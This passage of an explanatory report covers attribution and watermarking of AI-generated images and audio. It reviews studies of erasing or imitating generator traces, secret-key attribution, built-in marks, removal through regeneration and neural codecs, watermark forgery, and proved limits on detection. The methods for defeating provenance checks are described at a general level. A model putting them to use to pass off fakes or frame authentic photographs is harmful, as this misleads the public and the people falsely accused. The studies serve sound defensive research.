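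Attribution has a harder version of the same problem, because the list of candidates keeps growing and new models inherit features from old ones. *IncreFA* (2026) argues that this is making fixed classifiers impractical and that attribution methods have to be updated along with the generators. An operator who does this can probably keep up with popular models, but there will still be a period when nobody has trained a classifier on the output of a new or private model.

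### Erasing a trace and imitating another

Attribution is supposed to hold people accountable, so the people it would expose have a reason to defeat it. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, accepted for the 2026 SaTML security conference, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on faces from 12 generators. Six were GANs, three were diffusion models and three were variational autoencoders, an older design that learns to compress images and rebuild them. Yao and Juarez attacked only images that a method had attributed correctly.

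The best-informed attackers knew the attribution method completely. Others knew only which generators were on the list, and trained a substitute classifier on images from them. The least informed used mild compression, blur, noise or resizing. An attempt to erase a trace succeeded if the method attributed the image to any wrong generator, while an attempt to imitate one succeeded only if the image was attributed to the generator the attacker had chosen. The changes were too slight to notice. The table gives results, in per cent, for the best attack in each category against five of the methods.

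| What the method examines | Correct on untouched images | Erased, full knowledge | Erased, substitute | Erased, simple edit | Imitated, full knowledge | Imitated, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5 | 100.0 | 78.2 | 49.0 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Statistics of image frequencies | 94.9 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 14.0 |
| How quickly fine detail fades | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
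| Noise left after denoising | 66.7 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Deviation from real images in pixel values | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

Accurate methods were generally easy to defeat. The two that best resisted attackers without full knowledge were wrong about a third of the time on images nobody had touched. An attacker with full knowledge could still erase more than 90% of the traces they found. The simple edits are perhaps the most worrying part, because an upload can do similar damage by accident. (The success of simple edits against the neural network varied enormously from run to run, so the 49.0% is only a rough guide.)

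Attackers without inside knowledge never succeeded in imitating a trace more than about a quarter of the time. An attacker who wants to erase a trace can push the image towards any of eleven wrong answers, while one who wants to frame a particular company has to reach a single one. This gives companies some protection against being falsely blamed for a harmful image. The protection doesn't extend to using traces to tell real images from synthetic ones, because with two possible answers, escaping one means reaching the other. Traces left by diffusion models and variational autoencoders tended to be harder to erase but easier to imitate than those left by GANs.

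An image may still look synthetic after its model's trace is erased, whether it resembles the work of another generator or of no generator in particular. Yao and Juarez leave this gap between attribution and detection for later work. They tested research models that produced small pictures of faces, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial systems. University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds* mistakenly describes the strongest attackers as having full knowledge of the image generator. Those attackers had full knowledge of the attribution method and could only request images from the generators.

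### What a secret key adds

The substitute attacks work because anyone can train a classifier for the same task as the examiner's. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, propose keeping the task itself secret. For each generator *j*, a secret key selects a set *S*ⱼ of 32 values from the 196,608 in a colour image 256 pixels square. The examiner trains a network *R*ⱼ on images from that generator to predict those values from the whole picture. For a new image *x*, the examiner computes

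*e*ⱼ(*x*) = (1/32) Σ (*R*ⱼ(*x*)ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)², summed over the positions *i* in *S*ⱼ,

and names the generator with the smallest error. Each network has learned how its own generator relates neighbouring pixels, so it predicts less accurately on images from elsewhere. An attacker with the same software but the wrong key trains a network to predict different pixels.

SPRINT correctly attributed 99.17% of untouched images from the same 12 generators. Attackers who guessed at the key erased the trace in 0.54% of attempts and imitated a chosen generator in 0.10%. Attacks using substitute classifiers or simple edits succeeded about 1% of the time or less. SPRINT also distinguished six closely related versions of one GAN with 98.83% accuracy. Simply hiding part of an existing method worked badly. When the team concealed about half the measurements used by the frequency method in the table, its accuracy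 fell to 77%, and attackers could still erase the trace in most images.

Security depends on keeping the key secret, though a small leak does little harm. Attackers who learned eight of the 32 positions erased 1.2% of traces, while those who learned 16 erased 16.4% and those who learned all 32 erased 68.9%. None of the attackers could submit images to SPRINT and learn from the results. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that their results don't prove resistance to every possible substitute. In the earlier detector tests, attacks built on a varied set of detectors also fooled detectors outside the set, so an attack built on many guessed keys would be a natural next test.

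Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, uses a counting argument to show how much secrecy can help against an attacker who gets answers to queries. Suppose each query returns one of *M* possible answers, and any fixed attack works against at most a fraction *ρ* of the possible secrets. There are at most *M*^*q* possible sequences of answers to *q* queries, and each sequence leads to one final attack, so the attacker's chance of success is at most *M*^*q* · *ρ*. With yes-or-no answers and a *ρ* of one in a billion, 20 queries give at most about a 0.1% chance. By 30 queries the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

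This model is idealised, and Yao does not claim that it describes any real service. It does explain why a secret detector loses protection when the public can query it freely, especially if it returns detailed scores. Secrecy also cannot restore evidence that is missing from the image. SPRINT suits an auditor who can sample a known group of models in advance, for example to check whether a company is running the model it claims. It can't identify the source of an arbitrary image from the internet.

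### Marks tied to the generator

A developer can deliberately train a generator to leave a trace instead of depending on accidental ones. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Yu and colleagues added artificial marks to training images and found that the generators trained on them reproduced the marks in their output.

Stable Signature, which Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds the mark into the decoder of a latent diffusion model. The developer first trains a separate network to read a hidden message from an image, then adjusts the decoder until everything it produces contains the chosen message, typically 48 bits long. To check a picture, the developer extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the message. If the bits from unmarked images behaved like coin tosses, 41 or more would match by accident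 about once in three million images. Someone who downloads the model and runs it normally produces marked pictures.

Tree-Ring, which Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented the same year, places a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, without changing the model's weights. The checker runs the generation process approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. Because the pattern influences the picture's whole composition, it can survive edits that disturb individual pixels. But the pattern is present only if whoever runs the model uses the patterned noise.

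Other developers have tried giving each user a differently marked copy of the model, so that a harmful image could be traced to one account. *WOUAF* (2023) does this by altering the model's weights. To test whether an attacker could learn to recognise the mark, its developers trained a classifier on 10,000 marked and unmarked pictures. On images from new copies, the classifier was right only 66% of the time for one version of the method and 56% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

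### Why open weights change the answer

When a company hosts a model, the user sends a prompt and receives a picture. The company controls every step in between, so it can add a watermark by choosing the starting noise, using a decoder that marks its output, or altering the finished picture. The user may try to damage the watermark afterwards, but can't turn it off unless the company offers that choice.

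The holder of an open-weight model controls all those steps. A pattern in the starting noise disappears as soon as the user starts from ordinary noise. A mark in the weights is more persistent, because removing it means changing the model, but people often change open models for reasons unrelated to marking. Pandey's experiment shows that such changes can greatly alter a model's natural trace, even when nobody is trying to hide it. The decoder of Stable Diffusion 2 came from further training of the original Stable Diffusion decoder. In the main comparison, detection using either decoder caught at least 95% of the images made with that decoder but at most 26% of those made with the other.

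A deliberate mark may last longer, since its designers can train it to resist damage. *PALADIN* (2025) tests a mark carried by the model against changed generation settings and against repeated compression by other autoencoders. Compression weakened the mark only when it also visibly degraded the picture. This is good evidence of how the mark withstands edits to a finished image, but little evidence of whether it would survive someone retraining the generator.

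*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses retraining more directly. It puts the mark in the decoder and tests it against further training and the removal of parts of the network. It also considers collusion, in which several users combine their differently marked copies. The mark barely reduces image quality. On a standard measure where lower is better, the marked model scored 24.03 and Stable Signature scored 24.06, while two methods that mark the denoising network rather than the decoder scored 24.92 and 27.45.

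*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by sending it chosen prompts and examining the responses. The method still works after the model has been trained further, pruned, or stored at lower numerical precision. It could help a developer prove that a rival service is running a copy of its model, but it can't help an editor who has one picture and no access to the system that made it.

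A mark that survives a fixed set of changes may not survive an owner who can keep changing the model until the mark is gone. For authentication, it still seems safer to assume, as NIST warns, that a little further training may remove a built-in mark. Even a permanent mark would not help with older models that never had one, and copies of those models are already on people's computers, whatever the law requires of developers from now on.

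Built-in marks are still worth having in open models, because most users have no reason to remove them and many wouldn't know how. A mark can show that a picture probably came from a particular model, though someone could have forged it.

### Whether refusals keep deceptive media out of circulation

Hosted services can also refuse requests, which could leave fewer fakes to authenticate. Refusing is harder than marking, because a service can mark every picture without knowing its purpose, but to refuse the right requests it has to guess the user's intent from the prompt. The intent is fairly plain if the prompt asks for a named politician accepting a bribe, but a picture of a dented car or a parcel on a doorstep could illustrate an advertisement or support a false insurance claim.

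Succinct's benchmark of commercial detectors gives some indirect evidence about refusals. The researchers evidently obtained enough fraud-style pictures from Grok, Gemini and other generators to run their tests, though they did not measure how often the generators declined. A harmless-looking picture, such as an invented flood scene, can also become deceptive later if someone posts it as news, when it is too late for the service to refuse the request.

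Open-weight models limit the effect of both refusals and marking, because a person turned away by a hosted service can run a model at home that neither refuses the request nor marks the result. Strict refusals might even push the most determined users towards those models, in which case the most carefully made fakes would be the least likely to contain a watermark.

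## How hard is it to remove or forge an invisible watermark?

A hosted service can mark every picture it delivers, but it loses control of the picture once the user downloads it. The best current watermarks survive nearly all the changes pictures undergo in ordinary sharing. They are much weaker against deliberate attacks, especially those that use another AI model to rebuild the picture or sound. Watermarks can also be forged, which is more damaging than removal for someone who has to defend an authentic photograph.

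### Encoder, decoder, payload and threshold

Google's SynthID-Image adds its mark after the picture has been generated. A neural network called the encoder takes the picture *x* and a payload *c*, a string of bits that can identify the service or the customer, and returns a picture *f*(*x*, *c*) that looks the same. A second network, the decoder *g*, estimates the payload from a picture without needing the original.

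The two networks learn together. The encoder marks an image with a random payload, the training software applies a random edit *τ*, such as a rotation or compression, and the decoder tries to read the payload from the result. Gowal and colleagues express the goal as choosing *f* and *g* to minimise

E[ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*, *c*))), *c*)] while keeping *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*, *c*)) ≤ *ε*.

Here ℓ measures the reading errors, E averages them over many images, payloads and edits, and *d* measures how different two images look. The limit *ε* is the largest visible change the designers will tolerate. It forces a compromise because a stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer payload leaves less signal for each bit. In Google's tests, StegaStamp, an academic watermark from 2020, stayed fully detectable under added noise, but human raters saw more flaws in its images than in those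 of any other method tested.

SynthID handles detection separately from reading the payload. The decoder gives each picture a detection score, and the operator sets the threshold after training. Suppose the operator has scored *n* pictures known to be unmarked. For a new picture, the software computes

*ρ* = (1 + the number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

and reports a mark only if *ρ* is at most 0.001. This holds the false positive rate to 0.1% without any theory about how the scores are distributed, provided the new pictures resemble the ones used for calibration. It takes at least 999 calibration pictures to reach so low a value, and about a million to promise no more than one false positive in a million. A similar calculation with marked pictures lets the software withhold a verdict when the evidence is unclear.

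Google's other requirements come from running the system on a huge scale. During development, the team compared original and marked pictures side by side, and wanted the marks to be so faint that they could do little better than guess which was which. Marking should add only a single-digit percentage to the time needed to generate a picture. Decoding has to be efficient too, because Google expects platforms eventually to check most of what people share online. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures people have already downloaded, so an attack discovered next year may work on everything the present encoder has marked.

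Gowal and colleagues' threat model covers attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, alter its payload, copy the watermarking software or extract its secret keys. An attacker who has both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture has a much easier job. The researchers write that "achieving perfect security is impossible," so they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

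### Why a partly damaged mark can fail

Many watermarks have no separate detection score and, like Stable Signature, rely on counting the bits that match an expected message. Suppose the message has 100 bits and the software reports a mark when at least 70 match. If the decoder reads each bit correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a picture passes is

Σ C(100, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*), summed over *k* from 70 to 100,

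where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 100. On an unmarked picture the decoder is only guessing, so *p* is 0.5 and the picture passes about 4 times in 100,000. A platform that checked ten million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly flag about 390 of them.

An attack lowers *p* for marked pictures, and the pass rate doesn't fall in step with it.

| Bits read correctly, on average | Marked pictures that pass |
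|---|---|
| 90% | almost all |
| 80% | 99% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 60% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.004% |

An attacker therefore doesn't have to erase the message. Only about one picture in forty passes at a bit accuracy of 60%, although a reader might take that figure to mean that most of the mark survived. Readers need to know the threshold to interpret a robustness claim stated only as bit accuracy.

The operator could lower the threshold to 60 matching bits. About 54% of the attacked pictures would then pass, but so would 2.8% of unmarked ones, or more than 280,000 false alarms a day on the same platform. False alarms also increase when a service accepts several messages. If it gives each of a thousand customers a different message and accepts any of them at the 70-bit threshold, nearly 4% of unmarked pictures will match at least one.

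These calculations treat the bits as tosses of a fair coin, but Gowal and colleagues warn that a real decoder's bits usually don't behave that way. TrustMark's frequent false positives show that a working system's false positive rate can be much higher than the theoretical one, so an operator has to measure it on real unmarked pictures.

Reading a watermark's whole payload is harder than detecting the watermark. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits, and on average 99.59% of them were recovered after ordinary edits of random strength. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct in only about 57% of pictures. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the worst-damaged pictures, but designers still have to use some of the bits for redundancy. A detector may therefore find a SynthID mark in a damaged picture but be unable to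 identify which customer's service made it.

### How well marks survive ordinary edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and several published watermarks on 10,000 photographs against 30 kinds of edit, including rotations, colour filters, compression, added text and combinations of these. They chose edits that anyone can make on a phone and that leave the subject recognisable. The table gives the percentage of watermarked photographs detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The edits vary randomly in strength in the first column of results and are at their most severe in the other two.

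| Watermark | All edits, random strength | All edits, most severe | Combined edits, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| WAM | 90.6 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 31.2 |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8 | 68.8 | 21.5 |
| StegaStamp | 72.5 | 66.7 | 27.5 |
| InvisMark | 70.2 | 60.3 | 7.4 |

Google ran this comparison itself, using edits it had put together while developing SynthID, and the rival watermarks may have been trained to withstand different ones. Rotations, flips and crops hurt most of the rivals badly, and some of their designers had left such changes out of their own tests. The gap between SynthID-O and the others might shrink on a neutral set of edits. But SynthID-O was still detected 98% of the time after severe combined edits, so accidental loss through everyday handling is a fairly minor problem for it.

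Outside evidence shows that some SynthID watermarks survive posting on a social network. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (July 2026) used 200 pictures that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X. OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID mark in 36 of them, but no C2PA data in any, because X removes metadata on upload. The 18% detection rate doesn't measure robustness, because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark and most of the pictures had probably never carried one. The tool also found no mark in 200 real photographs. That is reassuring but weak evidence that false positives are rare, because a tool with a false positive rate as high as 1.5% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

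### Deliberate removal and regeneration

Cropping, compressing or recolouring a picture keeps most of the original pixel information, and designers can train a mark to survive the loss of the rest. Regeneration, by contrast, uses another generative model to produce a new picture that shows the same thing as the marked one. The mark consists of tiny deviations in pixel values that have nothing to do with the subject, so the second model is unlikely to reproduce them. Google says it made SynthID robust to some weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but it doesn't promise the same for strong ones.

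The largest public contest in removing watermarks, Erasing the Invisible, took place at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Participants had to remove the watermarks from a set of images with as little loss of quality as possible (*Competition 101*). The organisers told participants in the "beige-box" track which watermarking techniques they faced, but gave those in the black-box track no information about the watermarks. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The five best teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping visual quality high. People checked the final rankings.

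These were the best of several hundred teams, and they received feedback on their submissions while the contest ran. An attacker with no access to a decoder wouldn't know which attempts had worked. The watermarks also date from 2024 or earlier. Even so, the black-box track's result weakens the case for relying on a secret design to protect a watermark.

The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that in 2025 a research team removed marks more than half the time from the output of several systems, including SynthID and Stable Signature, without knowing how the marks worked or consulting a decoder. The headline goes well beyond this figure, since a removal rate of just over 50% would leave nearly half the marks readable. The figure also covers several systems together, so SynthID's own rate could be higher or lower.

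Reports from 2026 differ on how hard SynthID's watermark is to defeat. An August study, *MarkNull* (2026), reported that the mark withstood one kind of attack on 20 images from a Google generator but failed badly against more advanced ones. In April, TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* reported a developer's claim to have partly defeated the mark, which Google disputed. Ars Technica was more favourable in July, in *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). These judgements are compatible because a mark that is hard for most people to break can still fail against a specialist.

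The August study used only twenty images. Google doesn't publish its detection code, so the study also had to rely on the Gemini chatbot to report whether a mark was present. Gemini's answers have been inconsistent. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it about an altered picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first said that Google's AI had manipulated the picture, but in a third test said that it had not. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) reported that when he gave Gemini more files in the same chat, it repeated the result for the first file. Google said in July that it had fixed this. Anyone who checked a marked picture and its altered copy in a single chat before then could have recorded the wrong answer for the copy.

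The removal tests show fairly clearly that specialists can usually remove the academic watermarks and often SynthID. They give only a vague idea of how well other attackers would do. The studies used different images and different standards for acceptable damage, so nobody can derive a general failure rate from them. Whether some future watermark could withstand every such attack is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have proved limits under certain assumptions.

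Regeneration may also work against the attacker, because the second model's autoencoder can leave a new generator trace in the picture. But detectors are easy to fool, so an editor shouldn't count on finding that trace.

### Watermarks in speech and music

Audio watermarks work the same way. An encoder adds a faint signal to finished speech or music, and a decoder checks for it. The broadest survey, *SoK* (2025), covers 22 schemes and reproduces nine of them, for both speech and music. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) gives the most useful evaluation for authentication, because it separates the different classes of change to the audio and measures sound quality as well as detection.

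None of the speech watermarks in that evaluation withstood every class of change, though some did well against particular classes. Neural networks that process speech were generally effective at removing the watermarks. These included denoisers, which remove noise from a recording, and vocoders, which build a sound wave from a compact description of speech. Both could make the watermarks much harder to detect while measured quality stayed high.

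Neural codecs are the most troubling case because they can remove watermarks without anyone intending harm. Like an MP3 encoder, a neural codec compresses sound and reconstructs it, but it is trained on recordings of speech and stores only a very short code. A watermark isn't part of the speech, so the code has little room for it. Detection generally got worse as the codec used fewer bits, even where the speech still sounded good. If platforms adopt neural codecs to save bandwidth, they will routinely regenerate every recording their users upload, and may erase the watermarks.

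In November 2026, *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) still described recent speech watermarks as able to survive conventional sound processing but vulnerable to neural codecs not used in their training. It offers a partial remedy, which is to run marked speech through neural codecs during training, and it found that the choice of codec mattered a lot. Training with two efficient codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising resistance to unfamiliar codecs and to conventional processing, with limited loss of quality. That should help against accidental loss of the watermark, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker, who can pick a tool left out of the training. In September, *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) found that software for improving speech can also remove watermarks, and that models that generate the speech anew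 removed them most effectively.

### Why forgery is a separate weakness

A remover has to damage a watermark, while a forger has to produce one that the decoder accepts. In the 100-bit example, a marked picture starts near 100 matches, and the remover must push it below 70. An unmarked photograph starts near 50 matches with a message the software accepts, and the forger must raise that to 70 without visibly changing the scene. A watermark that resists one attack may not resist the other. For example, a strong pattern that is the same on every picture might be very hard to erase, but anyone who learned it could add it to a photograph of their choice.

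Gowal and colleagues train SynthID so that the mark depends on the picture, which should stop an attacker from copying a mark from one image to another. They also suggest confirming a mark only if the picture matches a soft hash that Google stored when it generated the picture. A forged mark on a real photograph would fail because Google never generated that photograph. However, storage costs money, and Google would have to delete old hashes as the database grew.

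Public access to the watermarking software also affects forgery and removal differently. If anyone can download the encoder or decoder, Gowal and colleagues consider removal so easy that defending against it becomes much less useful, and they see false positives as the greater concern.

According to *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*, attackers can insert forged audio watermarks that interfere with a genuine one or replace it. A synthetic recording could then appear to come from the wrong company, which would have to explain a recording it never produced. The company that made the recording would lose its evidence of having done so.

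For the photojournalist with a picture of a demonstration, a forged watermark is worse than a lost one. Losing a watermark removes one piece of evidence, but a forged mark from an AI company is false evidence that the picture is AI-generated. It is also hard to dispute, because most people understand that a detector estimates a probability and can be wrong, while the discovery of a company's own hidden mark seems like proof. An official accused of ordering violence at the demonstration could cite the result to dismiss the photograph.

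An incident in October 2026 gives some idea of the harm, although it involved false positives and no known forgery. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, when the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. A freelance photographer whose picture is already spreading will usually have less influence with Google than Full Fact did, and less time.

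The trivial AI edit that Young and colleagues describe would do similar harm without forgery, because an authentic photograph touched up with a Google tool may carry a genuine SynthID mark.

### Wider adoption and casual misuse

Companies have adopted SynthID quickly despite these weaknesses. Google announced in spring 2026 that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion images and videos. On 19 May, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, to complement C2PA manifests. Watermarked images had already been appearing on X for nearly a month. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio on 31 July.

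Google has also named the Korean company Kakao as a partner, and NVIDIA uses SynthID for video from its Cosmos models. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs began adding the mark to its audio in June (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). In October, Romero (2026) wrote in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google's checker would "soon" work with Apple's models. Meta instead uses its own watermark, Content Seal, according to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight. An editor who finds no SynthID mark therefore still has to consider Meta's.

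Broad adoption makes the watermark more useful but also gives attackers more to work with. When Gowal and colleagues described SynthID in 2025, only trusted testers could use the checking service, and the team listed query limits among its possible defences. Google opened a standalone checker to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). OpenAI has had a public checker since May and has let developers check files automatically since July. Any partner that runs the encoder itself also has marked and unmarked versions of the same pictures, which make attacks easier. The tests done before the release therefore describe a system less exposed to attack than the one now in use, though none of this shows that anyone has broken the current system on a large scale.

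Supporters of watermarking reasonably reply to the removal studies that a breakable watermark will still catch most people who share fakes, because they don't have a removal program and never think about watermarks. Google's stated aim of making attacks expensive fits this view, because even a small expense deters someone who only wants a joke or some attention.

Two cases from 2026 support the reply. In the summer, a picture that appeared to show US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, even though people had shared the picture as screenshots. In May, a picture of a huge crowd circulated as a photograph of a march in Britain on the 16th. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite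 the Kingdom march* reported a SynthID mark in that picture too. The picture had also been online since at least February, which alone disproved the caption.

Successes like these don't show what share of fakes the mark catches, because fact-checkers report the SynthID marks they find, while a fake that never had a mark, or lost it, is just another picture of unknown origin. For casual misuse, coverage (the share of generated pictures that are marked at all) probably matters more than resistance to attack. In the sample from X, 164 of the 200 pictures from OpenAI's model had no detectable mark, apparently because the company hadn't finished introducing it. Coverage will improve as older models that don't mark their pictures fall out of use, at least among people who rely on the large hosted services.

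The argument that watermarks help against casual misuse is weakest where someone has a lot to gain. A person forging evidence for a lawsuit, or a government preparing a false recording before an election, can hire a specialist or choose a model that adds no mark. People who get used to watermarks exposing clumsy fakes may also put more trust in careful fakes that pass. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that the technology could leave people worse off by creating false confidence in whatever it presents as genuine. How serious this is depends heavily on what a checking tool reports when it finds nothing. OpenAI's tool gives no definite conclusion in that case, because someone may have stripped the signals from the file.

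## Which limits have been proved, and what do the proofs assume?

Experiments show that particular attacks defeat particular detectors and watermarks, but they can't show whether a better design would hold. Several theorems address that question. How well any detector can separate real from synthetic pictures is limited by how much the two still differ after an attacker has edited the fakes. Under certain assumptions, no watermark survives every change that leaves a picture's quality intact. The open questions are mostly about the assumptions. Nobody has measured how much real photographs differ from edited fakes in the sense the detection theorem requires, and a large test on text produced evidence against the watermarking assumptions.

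### How far apart two sources are

A camera and a generator can each produce an enormous number of different pictures, some more often than others. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability that the camera produces picture *x*, and *Q*(*x*) for the probability that the generator does. The total variation distance between them is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, summed over all possible pictures.

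The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real pictures, *P*, and synthetic pictures, *Q*, is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if no picture could have come from both. If both distributions are known exactly, a detector can label a picture *x* synthetic whenever *Q*(*x*) is larger than *P*(*x*). *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) proves that, when real and synthetic items are equally common, this rule has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2 and no other rule does better. At a distance of 0.2, for example, the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time. The proof applies to anything with a finite number of possible values, such as video of limited length and fixed resolution.

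An older and better-known theorem limits the AUROC, which is another name for the AUC used in the detector tests. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At any threshold, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line equals the right-hand side of the formula. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55, and catching 90% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

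Sadasivan and colleagues were writing about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions, including those of photographs and recordings.

### Do better generators close the distance?

To conclude from the bound that detection is hopeless, one must also assume that more advanced models imitate human work more closely and so shrink the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues say this is hard to establish because the distance is extremely difficult to estimate from samples of realistic text. They offer evidence from two experiments. In a simulated language with sequences of three words, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. Larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, also came closer to human text after the team had sorted the vocabulary into five groups. Sorting words into groups discards information and can only reduce the true distance, so a small value there doesn't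 mean that the full texts are hard to tell apart. Neither experiment involved images or sound.

In practice, the two distributions need not be close. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that the formula does not imply that detection must always fail, because the limit depends on how much the sources overlap. A generated picture can look perfect to a person and still differ from photographs in fine detail. The winning detector in the NTIRE 2026 challenge reached an AUC of 0.972 on randomly distorted images, which requires a distance of at least 0.76 between the real and synthetic images in that test. Part of that distance may come from differences between the two collections that are unrelated to AI.

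Having more items to examine also helps. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that any distance above zero is enough if the detector gets enough independent samples from the same source, because the distance between whole collections approaches 1 as they grow. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) puts the number needed on the order of 1/δ² for a distance δ. Ignoring constant factors, that is 25 samples at a distance of 0.2 and 10,000 at 0.01. A platform investigating an account could use the hundreds of pictures it has posted, provided they all came from one source, but an editor with a single photograph has only one sample. Video frames don't count as independent samples because each closely resembles the one before.

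A watermark is designed to increase the distance, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their bound can be close to 1 for a model that watermarks its output. All these replies leave out an attacker who edits the fake before it reaches the detector.

### The best possible detector under attack

Suppose images come in only three types. Camera images fall into types 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and generated images with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5. An attacker can edit each generated image once, turning type 3 into type 2 or type 2 into type 1, and wants the edited images to resemble camera images as closely as possible.

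| | Camera | Generated, unedited | Generated, after the best one-step edits | Generated, if type 3 can also become type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Type 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Type 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from camera images | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

With one-step edits, the attacker can get at most 40% of fakes into type 1, because only fakes that began as type 1 or 2 can end there. Since 60% of camera images are type 1, a gap of 0.2 remains. A detector that accepts only type 1 as authentic achieves exactly this gap, because it accepts 60% of camera images and at most 40% of fakes.

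Testing on unaltered images doesn't reveal that a detector that accepts types 1 and 2 is vulnerable to attack. It accepts 90% of photographs and 40% of fakes, a lead of 0.5, which is the same as the stricter detector's lead (60% against 10%). But the attacker can turn every type 3 fake into type 2, and the looser detector then accepts all the fakes and only 90% of the photographs.

If type 3 can also become type 1 directly, the attacker can match the camera's distribution exactly. The best gap is then 0, and no amount of training data or computing power would help the detector.

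Yao proved the general version for NeurIPS 2026. Let *P* be the distribution of the images that the attacker wants to imitate, and let 𝒬 contain every distribution that the attacker can produce by editing. A detector *f* gives each image a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the imitated source. The theorem is

max over *f* of [ average of *f* under *P* − highest average of *f* under any *Q* in 𝒬 ] = min over *Q* in 𝒬 of TV(*P*, *Q*).

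The proof treats the problem as a game between the detector's designer and the attacker. If the attacker had to commit to a distribution *Q* first, the designer could accept an image whenever *P*(*x*) is at least *Q*(*x*). The acceptance rate would then be higher under *P* than under *Q* by exactly TV(*P*, *Q*), so the attacker would choose the *Q* that minimizes this distance. The designer actually has to commit first, but a theorem Maurice Sion proved in 1958 shows that the order makes no difference if the payoff is linear in each player's choice and each player's options form a closed, bounded set that includes all mixtures. These conditions hold because detectors can give intermediate scores and attackers can choose their edits at random. So there is one detector, fixed in advance, that achieves the limit against every permitted attack.

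The limit depends on the direction of the attack. In the three-type example, the same edits would not help an attacker make camera images look generated, because no edit leads towards type 3, so that gap stays at 0.5. Yao shows that neither direction is easier in general, and that a broad label tends to be an easier target than a narrow one. For example, making the photojournalist's picture resemble some kind of AI output is, on average, no harder than making it resemble the output of one particular generator.

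A platform can't raise the limit by compressing every upload, because applying the same processing to all pictures never increases the distance between their distributions. Compression can still help a particular detector by disrupting an attack built for it, as it did in some of the detector experiments, but an attacker who expects the compression can plan for it.

The theorem also doesn't specify which edits the attacker may make. If any edit is allowed, the limit is always 0, because the attacker could replace the fake with a real photograph of something else. That would fool the detector, but the false scene would be gone. A useful limit must apply only to edits that preserve what the fake is meant to show, and nobody has a mathematical definition of those edits.

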